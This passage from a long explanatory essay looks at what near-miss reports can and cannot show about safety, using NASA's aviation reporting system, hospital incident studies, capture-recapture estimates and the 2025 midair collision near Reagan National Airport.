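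Even a trial like this would measure the effect of a safety programme, not of any single prevented accident. If a miner hears the roof cracking and gets a crew of six out before it falls, the mine reports one roof fall without injury, just as it would if the roof fell when nobody was there. In Yorio and Moore's model, either report raises the odds of a death the next year by 2%.

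## What a count of voluntary reports measures

Most near-miss counts depend on people choosing to report. American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have sent more than 2.3 million such reports to NASA since 1976. NASA received about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. If the ratio of near misses to crashes were fixed, this increase would mean that 22 times as many crashes should be expected, or that safeguards were preventing 22 times as many. Neither is believable, so most of the increase must have come from something other than greater danger.

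### How NASA's system works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too soon and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators then learned another crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline, United, had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 in which NASA makes the case for confidential reporting, the United crew discovered their mistake only after landing, so they had escaped by luck.

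The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to discipline most people who reported. But *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, an account of how the system began, describes misgivings about giving reports to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run the programme. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

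Anyone involved in aviation can send a report, including mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators. Those who have broken a rule get some protection in return. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that they committed a violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificate if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
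- The FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

This offer influences what people report. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) reproduces 50 drone reports that NASA selected for relevance. In 17 of them, a drone operator admits to flying in restricted airspace or without the necessary permission. One of these operators wrote after three law enforcement officers came to ask about the flight. In another 14, someone in a crewed aircraft reports a near midair collision with a drone, or with something that might have been one. None of the 14 describes any evasive action or otherwise suggests that a pilot prevented a collision. Some of these encounters may have been lucky escapes, and others may not have been dangerous.

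Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA recruits them from among pilots, retired controllers and mechanics. They look for hazards that need quick attention and group reports about the same event. They also choose some reports for detailed analysis and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, then removes other identifying details and destroys the original. The anonymous version goes into a public database. If a report describes a hazard such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can correct it.

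Less than 20% of reports reach the public database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) gives estimates of 13% for all reports from 2008 to 2011 and 22% for those from controllers. Counting database entries would therefore overestimate controllers' share of the reports. The system's director, Linda Connell, told Rosenkrans that its budget was flat and that at some point NASA could not afford to select more. The number of entries thus depends partly on how many reports the analysts have time to process.

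### Why a lower bound is all that NASA offers

NASA warns everyone who requests its aviation incident data that the reports are voluntary and so are not a random sample of what happens in the air. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which might be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near midair collisions might seem more common in one area only because pilots there know about the reporting system and are more willing to use it. NASA says the numbers can show only a lower bound. If it receives 881 reports of a certain kind of event, at least 881 such events have occurred.

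A count of voluntary reports is a safe lower bound on the number of events only after someone has removed duplicate and mistaken reports. The FAA protects only people who can prove that they filed a report, so when two pilots stray from their assigned altitude together, each has a reason to file one. NASA combines the two reports into one database record, but its monthly intake figures count both. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify reports, and some events may not have happened as described. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements.

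Duplicates also complicate the formula for reports, which assumed one report per event. A more complete version is:

Reports = events × share noticed × share of those reported × reports per reported event

*Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, points out that people have nevertheless commonly treated NASA's data as statistically valid.

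### What has moved the number of reports

The most obvious influence on the count is exposure. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Reports then recovered to 85,541 in 2021 and 106,087 in 2023. The cause of the 2020 fall was clear, but a company whose business shrinks more gradually could easily credit a safety programme for a fall in its reports. Dividing reports by flights would help, but it would not show whether the remaining crews were reporting as readily as before.

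A new reporting channel can greatly increase the number of reports without any change in flying. In November 2009, NASA began to receive copies of reports from the FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program, a confidential scheme for controllers. The programme supplied 8,474 reports in 2010 and 7,826 in 2011, and controllers' share of all the reports NASA received rose from about 1% before 2010 to about 10%. The rise is very unlikely to reflect a tenfold increase in controllers' mistakes.

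Reports sent straight to NASA, taken alone, would have suggested the opposite. Controllers filed 1,689 of these in 2006 and 56 in 2011, a fall of 97%, because by then they had another place to report. In February 2026, controllers filed 266 of the 8,846 reports NASA received, or 3%. The small share could mean that controllers were making fewer mistakes, that they had become less willing to report, or that fewer of their reports were reaching NASA.

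Airline programmes have had an even larger effect. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 application to continue collecting reports, NASA expects 126,000 aviation reports a year. It expects airlines to forward 107,100 of these from their own reporting programmes and individuals to send the other 18,900 directly. The direct reports amount to about 1,575 a month, roughly four times the original 400. If airlines stopped forwarding reports, NASA's intake could fall by up to 85% without any change in safety, though many airline employees would presumably then write to NASA directly.

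News can also prompt people to report. In 2006, an airliner crashed in Kentucky after its pilots tried to take off from a runway that was too short. The director of ASRS told auditors that reports of aircraft using the wrong runway spiked afterwards. More pilots may have recognised the mistake as dangerous or decided it was worth reporting. Pilots are unlikely to have started making it more often just after a widely publicised crash.

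NASA said in its April 2026 newsletter that it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. February's total was well below this, but the monthly average for the first half of 2025 was about 11,000, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) by ACSF, which runs a reporting programme for smaller operators. Reports to ACSF's own programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggests that the season, safer flying or better training could explain the fall, but also that people may have reported less. Regulatory violations by ACSF members fell from six to none over the same months, which fits safer flying, but six is too few to settle the question.

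The number of alerts gives a rough idea of how much the additional reports have added. From 1976 to 2013, NASA issued about one alert for every 190 reports. From 2014 to 2023, it received 928,000 reports and issued some 1,560 alerts, or about one for every 600. The number of hazards found to merit an alert therefore did not increase in proportion to the number of reports. Many of the newer reports may describe hazards NASA already knew about, or analysts may have had less time for each one.

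These figures also show why voluntary reports cannot supply a Heinrich ratio. ASRS excludes accidents, so calculating a ratio would mean dividing the number of reports NASA receives by the number of accidents investigators record. Investigators record nearly every airline crash, but an unknown share of near misses goes unreported. Each new reporting channel would raise the number of reported near misses per accident, making flying look safer to anyone who treats a high ratio as a sign of safety. Differences in reporting may also help explain why airlines' rates of non-fatal events did not match their passengers' risk of death.

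### Asking pilots directly

Finding out how many events go unreported requires a method that doesn't rely on voluntary reports. NASA tried a telephone survey of airline pilots, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Interviewers asked pilots how often they had experienced events such as bird strikes and engine failures in the last 60 days, and how many hours and flights they had flown. Dividing the events by the flights or hours gives a rate. NASA selected the pilots at random from a list, so the answers would not depend on who chose to submit a report.

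GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Congress's auditors, praises the preparation for the survey. NASA studied how pilots remember events and tested three ways of questioning them in a trial with 600 interviews. It dropped face-to-face interviews because they were too expensive. Telephone interviews cost $85 each and postal questionnaires $67, but the telephone interviews had a higher response rate (81% compared with 70%) and left no questions unanswered. By the end of 2004, interviewers had completed 25,720 interviews for the main survey.

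NASA never published a full analysis, and in October 2007 the Associated Press reported that the agency had refused to release the data. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) recounts that an unnamed source told the AP that pilots in the survey had reported at least twice as many bird strikes, near midair collisions and runway incursions (aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway where they should not be) as official systems had recorded. If that was right, the official systems missed at least half of these events. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, replied that nobody should regard the survey's methods or data as validated.

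The difference may have other causes. For its bird-strike database, the FAA asks pilots to report only strikes that cause significant damage, but NASA's interviewers asked about all strikes. A near midair collision between two airliners involves at least four pilots, any of whom could have been in the sample. If researchers scaled up from the pilots interviewed to all airline pilots without allowing for this, they could count the same event four times. They could not easily remove the duplicates because NASA, to protect pilots, did not ask for the date of an event or the aircraft involved.

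The sample was also less representative than NASA had intended. There were roughly 100,000 airline pilots, but NASA's list covered only about 37,000. It came from a public register that pilots could ask to leave, and NASA narrowed it to people with qualifications that airline pilots often hold. The list therefore overrepresented captains and pilots of large aircraft. Interviewers never located about a quarter of the sampled pilots. NASA often quoted a completion rate of more than 80%, but GAO puts the response rate at 64% to 67% after allowing for the missing pilots.

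Even a perfect sample of this size would have been too small to track rare events. NASA wanted to detect a 20% change from one year to the next. About 8,000 interviews a year were enough to do that for roughly half of the main questions, but a statistician who had worked on the project estimated that detecting such a change in complete engine failures would require interviewing about 40,000 pilots.

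The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found more basic problems in the answers. Its parent body, the National Academies, summarises these as implausibly large numbers of events and a tendency to round to convenient figures. NASA had built few checks into the interviewers' software, partly because it did not want to second-guess pilots. When an event is rare, one mistake can greatly distort the total. If seven pilots in 7,000 have each had one engine failure and an interviewer types 20 instead of 0 for another pilot, the total rises from 7 to 27.

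*Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that the council concluded nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends in safety. The survey had cost $11 million, according to AviationPros' *Panel*. GAO, however, called the project a successful proof of concept whose problems a new survey could fix. It also noted that if the errors stayed constant, the trends could in theory be right even though the totals were wrong. In one early result that looked plausible, the rate at which pilots left the cockpit to deal with disruptive passengers fell from about 800 to 300 per 100,000 flight hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

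A reliable survey could have helped explain why official counts of pilot-reported near midair collisions fell from 211 in 2001 to 144 in 2004, almost exactly the years it covered. A similar fall in pilots' answers to interviewers would have been good evidence that near collisions had become rarer. If the answers had stayed level, pilots had probably become less inclined to report. We can't safely tell which happened from the data NASA collected. The claim that official systems missed half of all events is therefore a reason to suspect under-reporting, but we can't use it to estimate how much there was.

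### How much goes unreported

Reporting rates are better measured for bird strikes, which often leave physical evidence. GAO cites estimates that up to 80% of strikes on civil aircraft never reach the FAA's database. Richard Dolbeer's *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting* (2009), a study for the FAA, estimated that people reported about 20% of strikes at larger American airports in the early 1990s and 39% from 2004 to 2008. Even if birds had hit the same number of aircraft in both periods, the number of recorded strikes would have nearly doubled.

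Hospitals can compare staff reports with patients' records by having reviewers read a sample of patients' notes for signs that something went wrong, then check whether anyone filed a report. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) reports such a review of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital. Reviewers found 303 incidents in the notes, of which staff had reported 33. Staff had also reported 21 incidents that the reviewers missed. Incidents had harmed the patient in 110 admissions. The review identified all 110, and the reporting system identified six.

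American results are similar or worse. The health department's inspector general, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), estimated that staff had reported 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older. Staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared several methods of finding harmful events, using the records of 795 patients in three American hospitals with well-established safety programmes. Together the methods found 393 harmful events, of which voluntary reports accounted for four.

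| Events | Share reported | Events for each one reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bird strikes, early 1990s | 20% | 5 |
| Bird strikes, 2004 to 2008 | 39% | 3 |
| Incidents in an English hospital | 11% | 9 |
| Harm to American Medicare patients | 14% | 7 |
| Harm in three American hospitals | 1% | 98 |

No standard multiplier could correct a count, because the last column ranges from 3 to 98. The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to look for. For example, a reviewer may record a drug rash as harm when the nurse who treated it considers it a normal side effect. This would lower the share reported even if nurses report everything they regard as an incident.

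A hospital that wants to use reports as a measure must estimate what share of incidents its staff report and repeat the estimate whenever it changes how they report.

### Ways to measure reporting intensity

A random survey is one way to do this, if it avoids NASA's mistakes. The National Academies point out that valid statistical conclusions about a population require a probability sample, meaning one whose members are chosen at random. A hospital could ask 200 randomly chosen nurses each month what went wrong on their last shift. The nurses would still have to remember the events and be willing to admit them, and they could not report errors they had not noticed.

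Sensors don't have this problem, since a flight recorder registers that an aircraft descended too fast even if neither pilot noticed. But someone must decide in advance what counts as too fast, and changing that threshold changes the count. Sensors also miss events that don't affect the measurements, such as a misunderstanding the crew corrected before touching the controls. According to GAO, the digital flight data available when NASA planned its survey did not cover all airlines or show what pilots were thinking.

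Independent audits, such as the reviews of hospital notes, can find events that staff noticed but did not report. However, they depend on what staff wrote down, and even careful reviewers miss some events. Reviewers at the English hospital missed 21 incidents that its reporting system recorded. An audit also costs far more per event than collecting voluntary reports, so hospitals usually review a small sample.

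A *seeded test* measures detection more directly. Someone inserts a known failure and checks whether people find it. Suppose the pharmacy in the earlier example, which files 100 reports a month, has 1,000 prescriptions with a wrong dose, and its manager does not know this. The manager secretly adds 100 fake prescriptions with wrong doses, making sure that none can reach a patient. The pharmacists notice 25 and report 10 of these. If they notice and report real errors at the same rates, their reporting intensity is 10%, and their 100 genuine reports imply about 1,000 wrong doses. With only 100 fake prescriptions, chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from roughly 570 to 1,800.

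When the pharmacy's reports later rise to 300, the manager can repeat the test. If pharmacists again report about 10 of the 100 fakes, the number of errors has probably tripled. If they report about 30, the number of errors has probably stayed the same and the pharmacists have become better at noticing and reporting them.

Seeded tests can show that detection is much worse than expected. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A count of confiscated weapons would not have revealed this, because screeners cannot count what they miss. But the result applies only to weapons hidden as skilfully as the investigators hid theirs. Passengers who forget they have a gun in their bag are presumably much easier to catch. A test makes detection look worse than it is if the seeds are harder to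 find than real failures, and better if they are easier. People who suspect a test may also pay more attention than usual.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping sources

An analyst can also estimate the number of missed events from two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

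Suppose pilots report 200 near midair collisions in a year, and radar detects 150. When analysts compare the lists, they find 30 events on both. Pilots therefore reported 30 of the 150 events that radar detected, or 20%. If they also reported 20% of the events that radar missed, their 200 reports are 20% of the total, which must be 1,000:

Total events ≈ (pilot reports × radar detections) / events on both lists = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

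The two lists together contain 320 different events (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 appear on neither. The estimate is not very precise because it depends on an overlap of only 30 events. Allowing for chance gives a range of roughly 750 to 1,300 for the total number of events.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes the two sources are independent, meaning that events radar detects are just as likely as other events to appear in a pilot's report. Suppose there are really 2,000 events, 500 of them close to large airports. Near those airports, pilots report 30% and radar detects 20%, which gives 150 reports, 100 detections and an overlap of 30. Elsewhere, pilots and radar each pick up only one event in 30, which adds 50 reports and 50 detections but only about two events to the overlap. The totals are again 200 reports and 150 detections, with an overlap of about 32, so the formula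 gives about 940 events, less than half the true number.

This kind of error is common because conspicuous events tend to appear on every list, and it makes the estimate too low. If each source covers what the other misses, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. This could happen if radar works best at high altitude and most pilots' reports come from low altitude. Analysts can reduce both errors by making separate estimates for each area or type of event, if they have enough events in each.

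At the English hospital, staff reported 54 incidents, reviewers found 303 in the notes, and 33 were on both lists. The formula gives 54 × 303 / 33, or about 496 incidents, compared with the 324 that the two methods found between them. The estimate of 496 may well be too low, because incidents that staff considered important were probably more likely both to be reported and to appear in the notes.

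The method also requires someone to recognise the same event on both lists, and the confidentiality that encourages people to report can prevent this. NASA's public database gives the month of an incident and a six-hour period of the day, and often omits the airport. An outside researcher could rarely match such a record to a radar track. NASA's own analysts could do so before they remove the identifying details, but only if they planned the comparison in advance.

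### Finding hazards without counting them

People who run reporting systems can fairly reply that they never set out to count anything. NASA says the real power of its data is in the stories people tell about what happened and why. The FAA advises against using the reports for trends but says they may be very effective for identifying hazards. To identify hazards, it doesn't matter whether people report 5% or 50% of events, as long as somebody reports each important hazard soon enough. If pilots meet the same hazard 20 times, and each encounter independently has a 10% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

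One report can be enough to prompt a correction. In 2023, NASA issued an alert about the charts for a radio beacon called Gipper. Aircraft waiting near a beacon fly in a loop called a holding pattern, and the pilot and controller need to agree on its direction. An FAA office found that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the pattern. It informed the Chicago control centre and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. More reports of the same discrepancy would have raised NASA's count without making the correction more useful.

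That year, NASA also relayed a concern about markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the required standards, but agreed to enlarge an X painted on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the area for one in use. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and not every alert leads to a repair. When NASA raised a problem with ramp procedures at Charlotte, the reply was that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions and that the airport was working with its controllers.

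This defence is convincing about finding hazards, though a rare hazard may still go unreported for years if none of the few people who encounter it writes in. Correcting a chart also doesn't show how many collisions were prevented, since controllers or collision-warning equipment might have kept the aircraft apart anyway. In its paper of about 2002, NASA called preventing accidents and deaths the ultimate achievement of a reporting system. Its 2026 anniversary newsletter still credits ASRS with contributing to important safety rules, but NASA now calls the number of incidents and accidents prevented "unknowable".

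## Whether a near miss shows safety or danger

Even if people reported every near miss, it would not be obvious whether a long list of them was good or bad news. Each near miss is evidence that trouble starts more often than people thought. Since nobody was hurt, it is also evidence that trouble ends well more often than they thought. The expected number of accidents depends on both:

Accidents per year = events per year × chance that an event causes harm

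Suppose a port's cranes drop about 10 loads a year, and its managers believe that one drop in 100 injures someone, so they expect one injury every ten years. The next year the cranes drop 20 loads and nobody is hurt. If the one-in-100 figure comes from thousands of drops at other ports, 20 more harmless ones barely change it, and the managers should worry that expected injuries have doubled. If the figure was only a guess, and they have good reason to think that 20 drops was an unlucky year, the harmless drops are mildly reassuring.

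A port that has only its own records can learn very little from its near misses about whether it is safe or dangerous. It would estimate injuries per year by multiplying drops per year by injuries per drop, and the number of drops cancels out. To learn more, it needs some other way to judge how dangerous a drop is.

A port can judge whether a dropped crane load shows safety or danger by looking at how the drop ended. If a fence kept everyone out of the area under the crane, the fence will probably do the same next time, so the harmless ending is good evidence of safety. If the load landed where a docker had been standing a minute earlier, the ending is weak evidence about the next drop, and the port has mainly learned that its cranes drop loads near people. Even when a safeguard prevents harm, the near miss can be alarming if that safeguard was the last of several and the others had failed.

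### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path that followed the river's east bank and passed under the approach to that runway.

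Helicopters on that part of the route had to stay at or below 200 feet. In *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glidepath, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

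"Visual separation" normally kept them apart: a pilot tells the controller that the other aircraft is in sight and promises to stay clear of it. The helicopter crew made this promise twice in the last two minutes. They may have been looking at a different aircraft, since flight 5342 was one of five airliners approaching from the south in the dark.

For its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB obtained radar counts of earlier encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport. The counts cover 944,179 take-offs and landings from October 2021 to December 2024. The table gives the three distance criteria, and its last column shows how high the chance of a collision per encounter could have been, given that none of these encounters ended in one.

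| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters | Per month | Upper bound on chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (6,076 feet) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 | 1.4% |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 | 3.5% |

The first row includes all the encounters in the other two. Nearly all the encounters happened while the airliner was arriving, including all 85 in the last row.

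### How little a clean record proves

The upper bounds come from a short calculation. If every encounter has the same chance *p* of ending in a collision, independently of the rest, the chance that *n* encounters all end harmlessly is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If *p* were higher than the bound, the probability of a clean record would have been below 5%.

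The upper bound on the chance of a collision per encounter is about 1 in 5,000 for all 15,214 encounters and 3.5%, or about 1 in 28, for the 85 very close ones. No airline would knowingly accept that second risk on a single landing. The true chance may have been far lower, but 85 very close encounters without a collision do not show that it was.

Counting thousands of distant encounters makes each one look safer, but it does not lower the number of collisions that the airport's record allows. Multiplying either bound by its number of encounters gives three collisions in 39 months, or almost one a year. The result is the same because the number of encounters cancels out, as the number of dropped loads did. By this method, an airport would need 300 years without a collision to show that it has fewer than one per century.

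### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that the encounters were comparable, but they were not. The 15,214 encounters include many in which a helicopter pilot could see the airliner clearly and passed far behind it. The radar counts do not show which ones these were. Runway 33, where the approach crossed close above Route 4, handled only about 4% of arrivals. If 20 of the 85 closest encounters happened there at night, the bound for those encounters would be 14%.

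The count also depends on the distances chosen. Two aircraft at the same height and 1,400 feet apart count among the 85 but not among the 210. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Jana Price (2026) noted that close encounters had no standard definition and that successive estimates of their number had conflicted.

The encounters were also not independent. Half of the helicopter flights through the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened (260 of 523, in the 13 months up to the crash) went above the altitude limit at least once. On its investigation page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB partly blames the Army for not making sure pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be. If the same error repeatedly puts helicopters too high,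 and they miss the jets only because the jets usually land on another runway, then 85 harmless encounters are much weaker evidence of safety than 85 independent tests would be.

Traffic at the airport was also increasing, so even a correct bound for 2022 might have been too low for 2025. The past success of visual separation may have added to the danger. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy testified to Congress that visual separation had worked so often that controllers came to expect it to work, which made it harder to notice when it was failing.

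Finally, the record contains no collision only because the count stops in December 2024. Including January 2025 would add about two very close encounters and one collision, and raise the upper bound from 3.5% to about 5%. But the longer count would be biased too. Investigators examined this airport so closely because a collision had happened there, and other airports may have had just as many close encounters without one. One collision in about 87 very close encounters is therefore not a reliable estimate of the usual risk.

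### Data that nobody used

Before the crash, no organisation was tracking these encounters. The FAA had the radar data, but the NTSB found that the agency had not used them for this purpose. PSA Airlines had no access to the data. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety, and its near-miss system contained no reports from the area.

Some of the available figures were reassuring. Airliners carry equipment that warns of a nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, tells the pilot to climb or descend. Near Reagan National it issued 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th out of 257. But the equipment withholds these instructions when an aircraft descends below 900 feet, because following them so close to the ground would be dangerous. It therefore could not issue them where the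 helicopters passed closest to landing jets.

The FAA also had software that picked out risky encounters for its staff to review. It flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without breaking one if its pilot had promised to keep clear.

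Some people recognised the danger before the crash, though an analyst looking at all 257 airports in 2024 might reasonably have started elsewhere. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not do so, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation from senior management. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for ground movements. It removed that part of Route 4 in March 2025, six weeks after the crash.

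### "It almost happened" and "it did not happen"

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions at Georgetown University, have run a series of experiments on why near misses so often fail to alarm people. In the first, reported in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), participants judged a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Both students and NASA staff rated the manager with the near miss much like the successful one, although only luck had prevented a failure.

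Dillon and Tinsley's next experiment tested whether near misses also change what people do. Students operated a simulated vehicle day by day and earned money according to the results. They could look up the estimated chance of wheel damage. Everyone received the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group tended to take more risk.

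This design matters because, as the port example shows, feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. When nobody knows how dangerous something is, a harmless outcome is some evidence that it is fairly safe. But a student who already has an estimate of wheel damage learns little from hearing that earlier vehicles got through by luck. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate, and think that near misses lower the first without necessarily changing the second. If so, asking a manager for a probability would not reveal the problem, because the manager could give the same number as before and still make a riskier choice.

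Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect with natural disasters. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, they argue that people mistake good luck for resilience. A homeowner whose house survived because the storm turned away may conclude that the house can withstand storms.

How people respond to a near miss depends largely on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports experiments on hazards such as hurricanes, in which people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Information about the harm an event nearly caused can make a resilient near miss a vulnerable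 one. For example, someone who hears only that a hurricane missed the town may stay at home next time, while someone who also hears that a tree came down inches from a neighbour's bedroom is more likely to leave.

A near-miss report can therefore make people more or less careful depending on its wording. Suppose a helicopter passes 150 feet below a landing jet. Two reports could both be accurate if one states that the helicopter pilot maintained visual separation and the jet landed normally, and the other states that the jet's crew never saw the helicopter and only 150 feet separated the two aircraft.

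*Interpreting Near Misses*, from the industrial hygienists' association AIHA, goes too far when it says the research is "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. Much of this evidence comes from people responding to imagined situations, and they may act differently in a real storm. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. The experiments are good evidence that near misses can make people complacent, but they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

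### What airlines learn from

In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same pattern in the records of 64 commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after accidents at other airlines. They improved after near misses only when there had been obvious signs of danger, according to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near-miss incidents*.

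Part of the improvement after an airline's own accident may be chance. Accidents are rare, so an airline that has just had one will usually have fewer in the next few years even if it changes nothing. Chance can't easily explain why airlines also improved after accidents elsewhere, or why only some near misses were followed by improvement. But near-miss counts depend on reporting in a way that accident counts do not, and an airline that begins to take a hazard seriously may also report it more often. Greater attention to safety could therefore be partly a cause of alarming near-miss reports as well as a result of them.

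Near misses are too common for airlines to investigate them all. The Enterprise cites research that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, and crews presumably correct most of these errors within seconds. But the few that ended well by luck look much like the rest. Peter Madsen told Brigham Young University's newspaper, The Daily Universe, that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that ones they consider benign may be "slipping through the cracks" (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016).

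Even when a near miss is obviously dangerous, it may not lead to a change. The 2013 near collision at Reagan National alarmed the controllers and led them to propose a solution, but the people who could change the route did not act on it.

### Strong safeguards or accumulated luck

At the end of 2024, the airport's clean record fit both the claim that the 85 closest encounters were prevented collisions and the opposite view, that the airport had been lucky 85 times.

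Suppose each of these encounters had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a collision under strong safeguards and a 1 in 100 chance under weak ones. Despite this hundredfold difference in risk, 85 encounters without a collision would be only 2.3 times as likely under strong safeguards (99%) as under weak ones (43%). Someone who had thought strong and weak safeguards equally likely should now be 70% confident that the safeguards are strong. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 encounters without a collision, or more than 11 years at 26 encounters a year.

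Even then, nobody would know how many collisions the safeguards had prevented, because a clean record puts an upper bound on the chance of a collision with the safeguards in place, not without them. The safeguards prevented about 42 collisions if half of the 85 encounters would have ended in one had no pilot or controller acted, but none if all 85 pairs of aircraft would have missed each other anyway.

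Choosing between these possibilities requires finding out what kept each pair of aircraft apart. Radar can't show this, because a helicopter that turns to pass behind a jet and one whose crew never notices the jet can leave similar tracks. Pilots' reports are better evidence. The FAA's database of near midair collisions has 30 records from near the airport between 1987 and March 2021. It rates three as "critical", or avoided by chance, and 24 as "potential", or probably avoided because a pilot acted. These ratings suggest that pilots prevented most of the collisions, but the database received less than one report a year from around the airport, while radar later recorded about two very close encounters a month. Pilots who never saw the other aircraft could not report it, so lucky escapes are probably the most under-represented.

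One detailed report can reveal more about a safeguard than a count of all the reports. In April 2024, an airline pilot told NASA's reporting system about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below the aircraft on the approach to runway 19. The pilot never saw it and got no warning from the controller. The collision-warning equipment alerted the crew to watch their vertical speed, and they adjusted their descent until it indicated that they were clear. The incident could count in the airport's favour because a safeguard worked. It also shows that the crew had only the equipment to rely on, which would have given no such instruction at the height where flight 5342 collided with a helicopter.

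A safeguard can still be hard to tell from luck when it is a person who happens to be looking the right way. On 1 May 2025, three months after the collision, another Black Hawk came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically of an airliner near the airport. FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport* quotes a comment that "we're lucky" a controller saw the problem. How reliable a safeguard the controller is depends on how often controllers see such a conflict in time. Homendy's testimony cites an experiment in which expert tower controllers took, on average, between 14 and 204 seconds to notice various abnormal events. In January, the tower alarm sounded about 20 seconds before the aircraft collided.

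## How to estimate the harm that a catch averted

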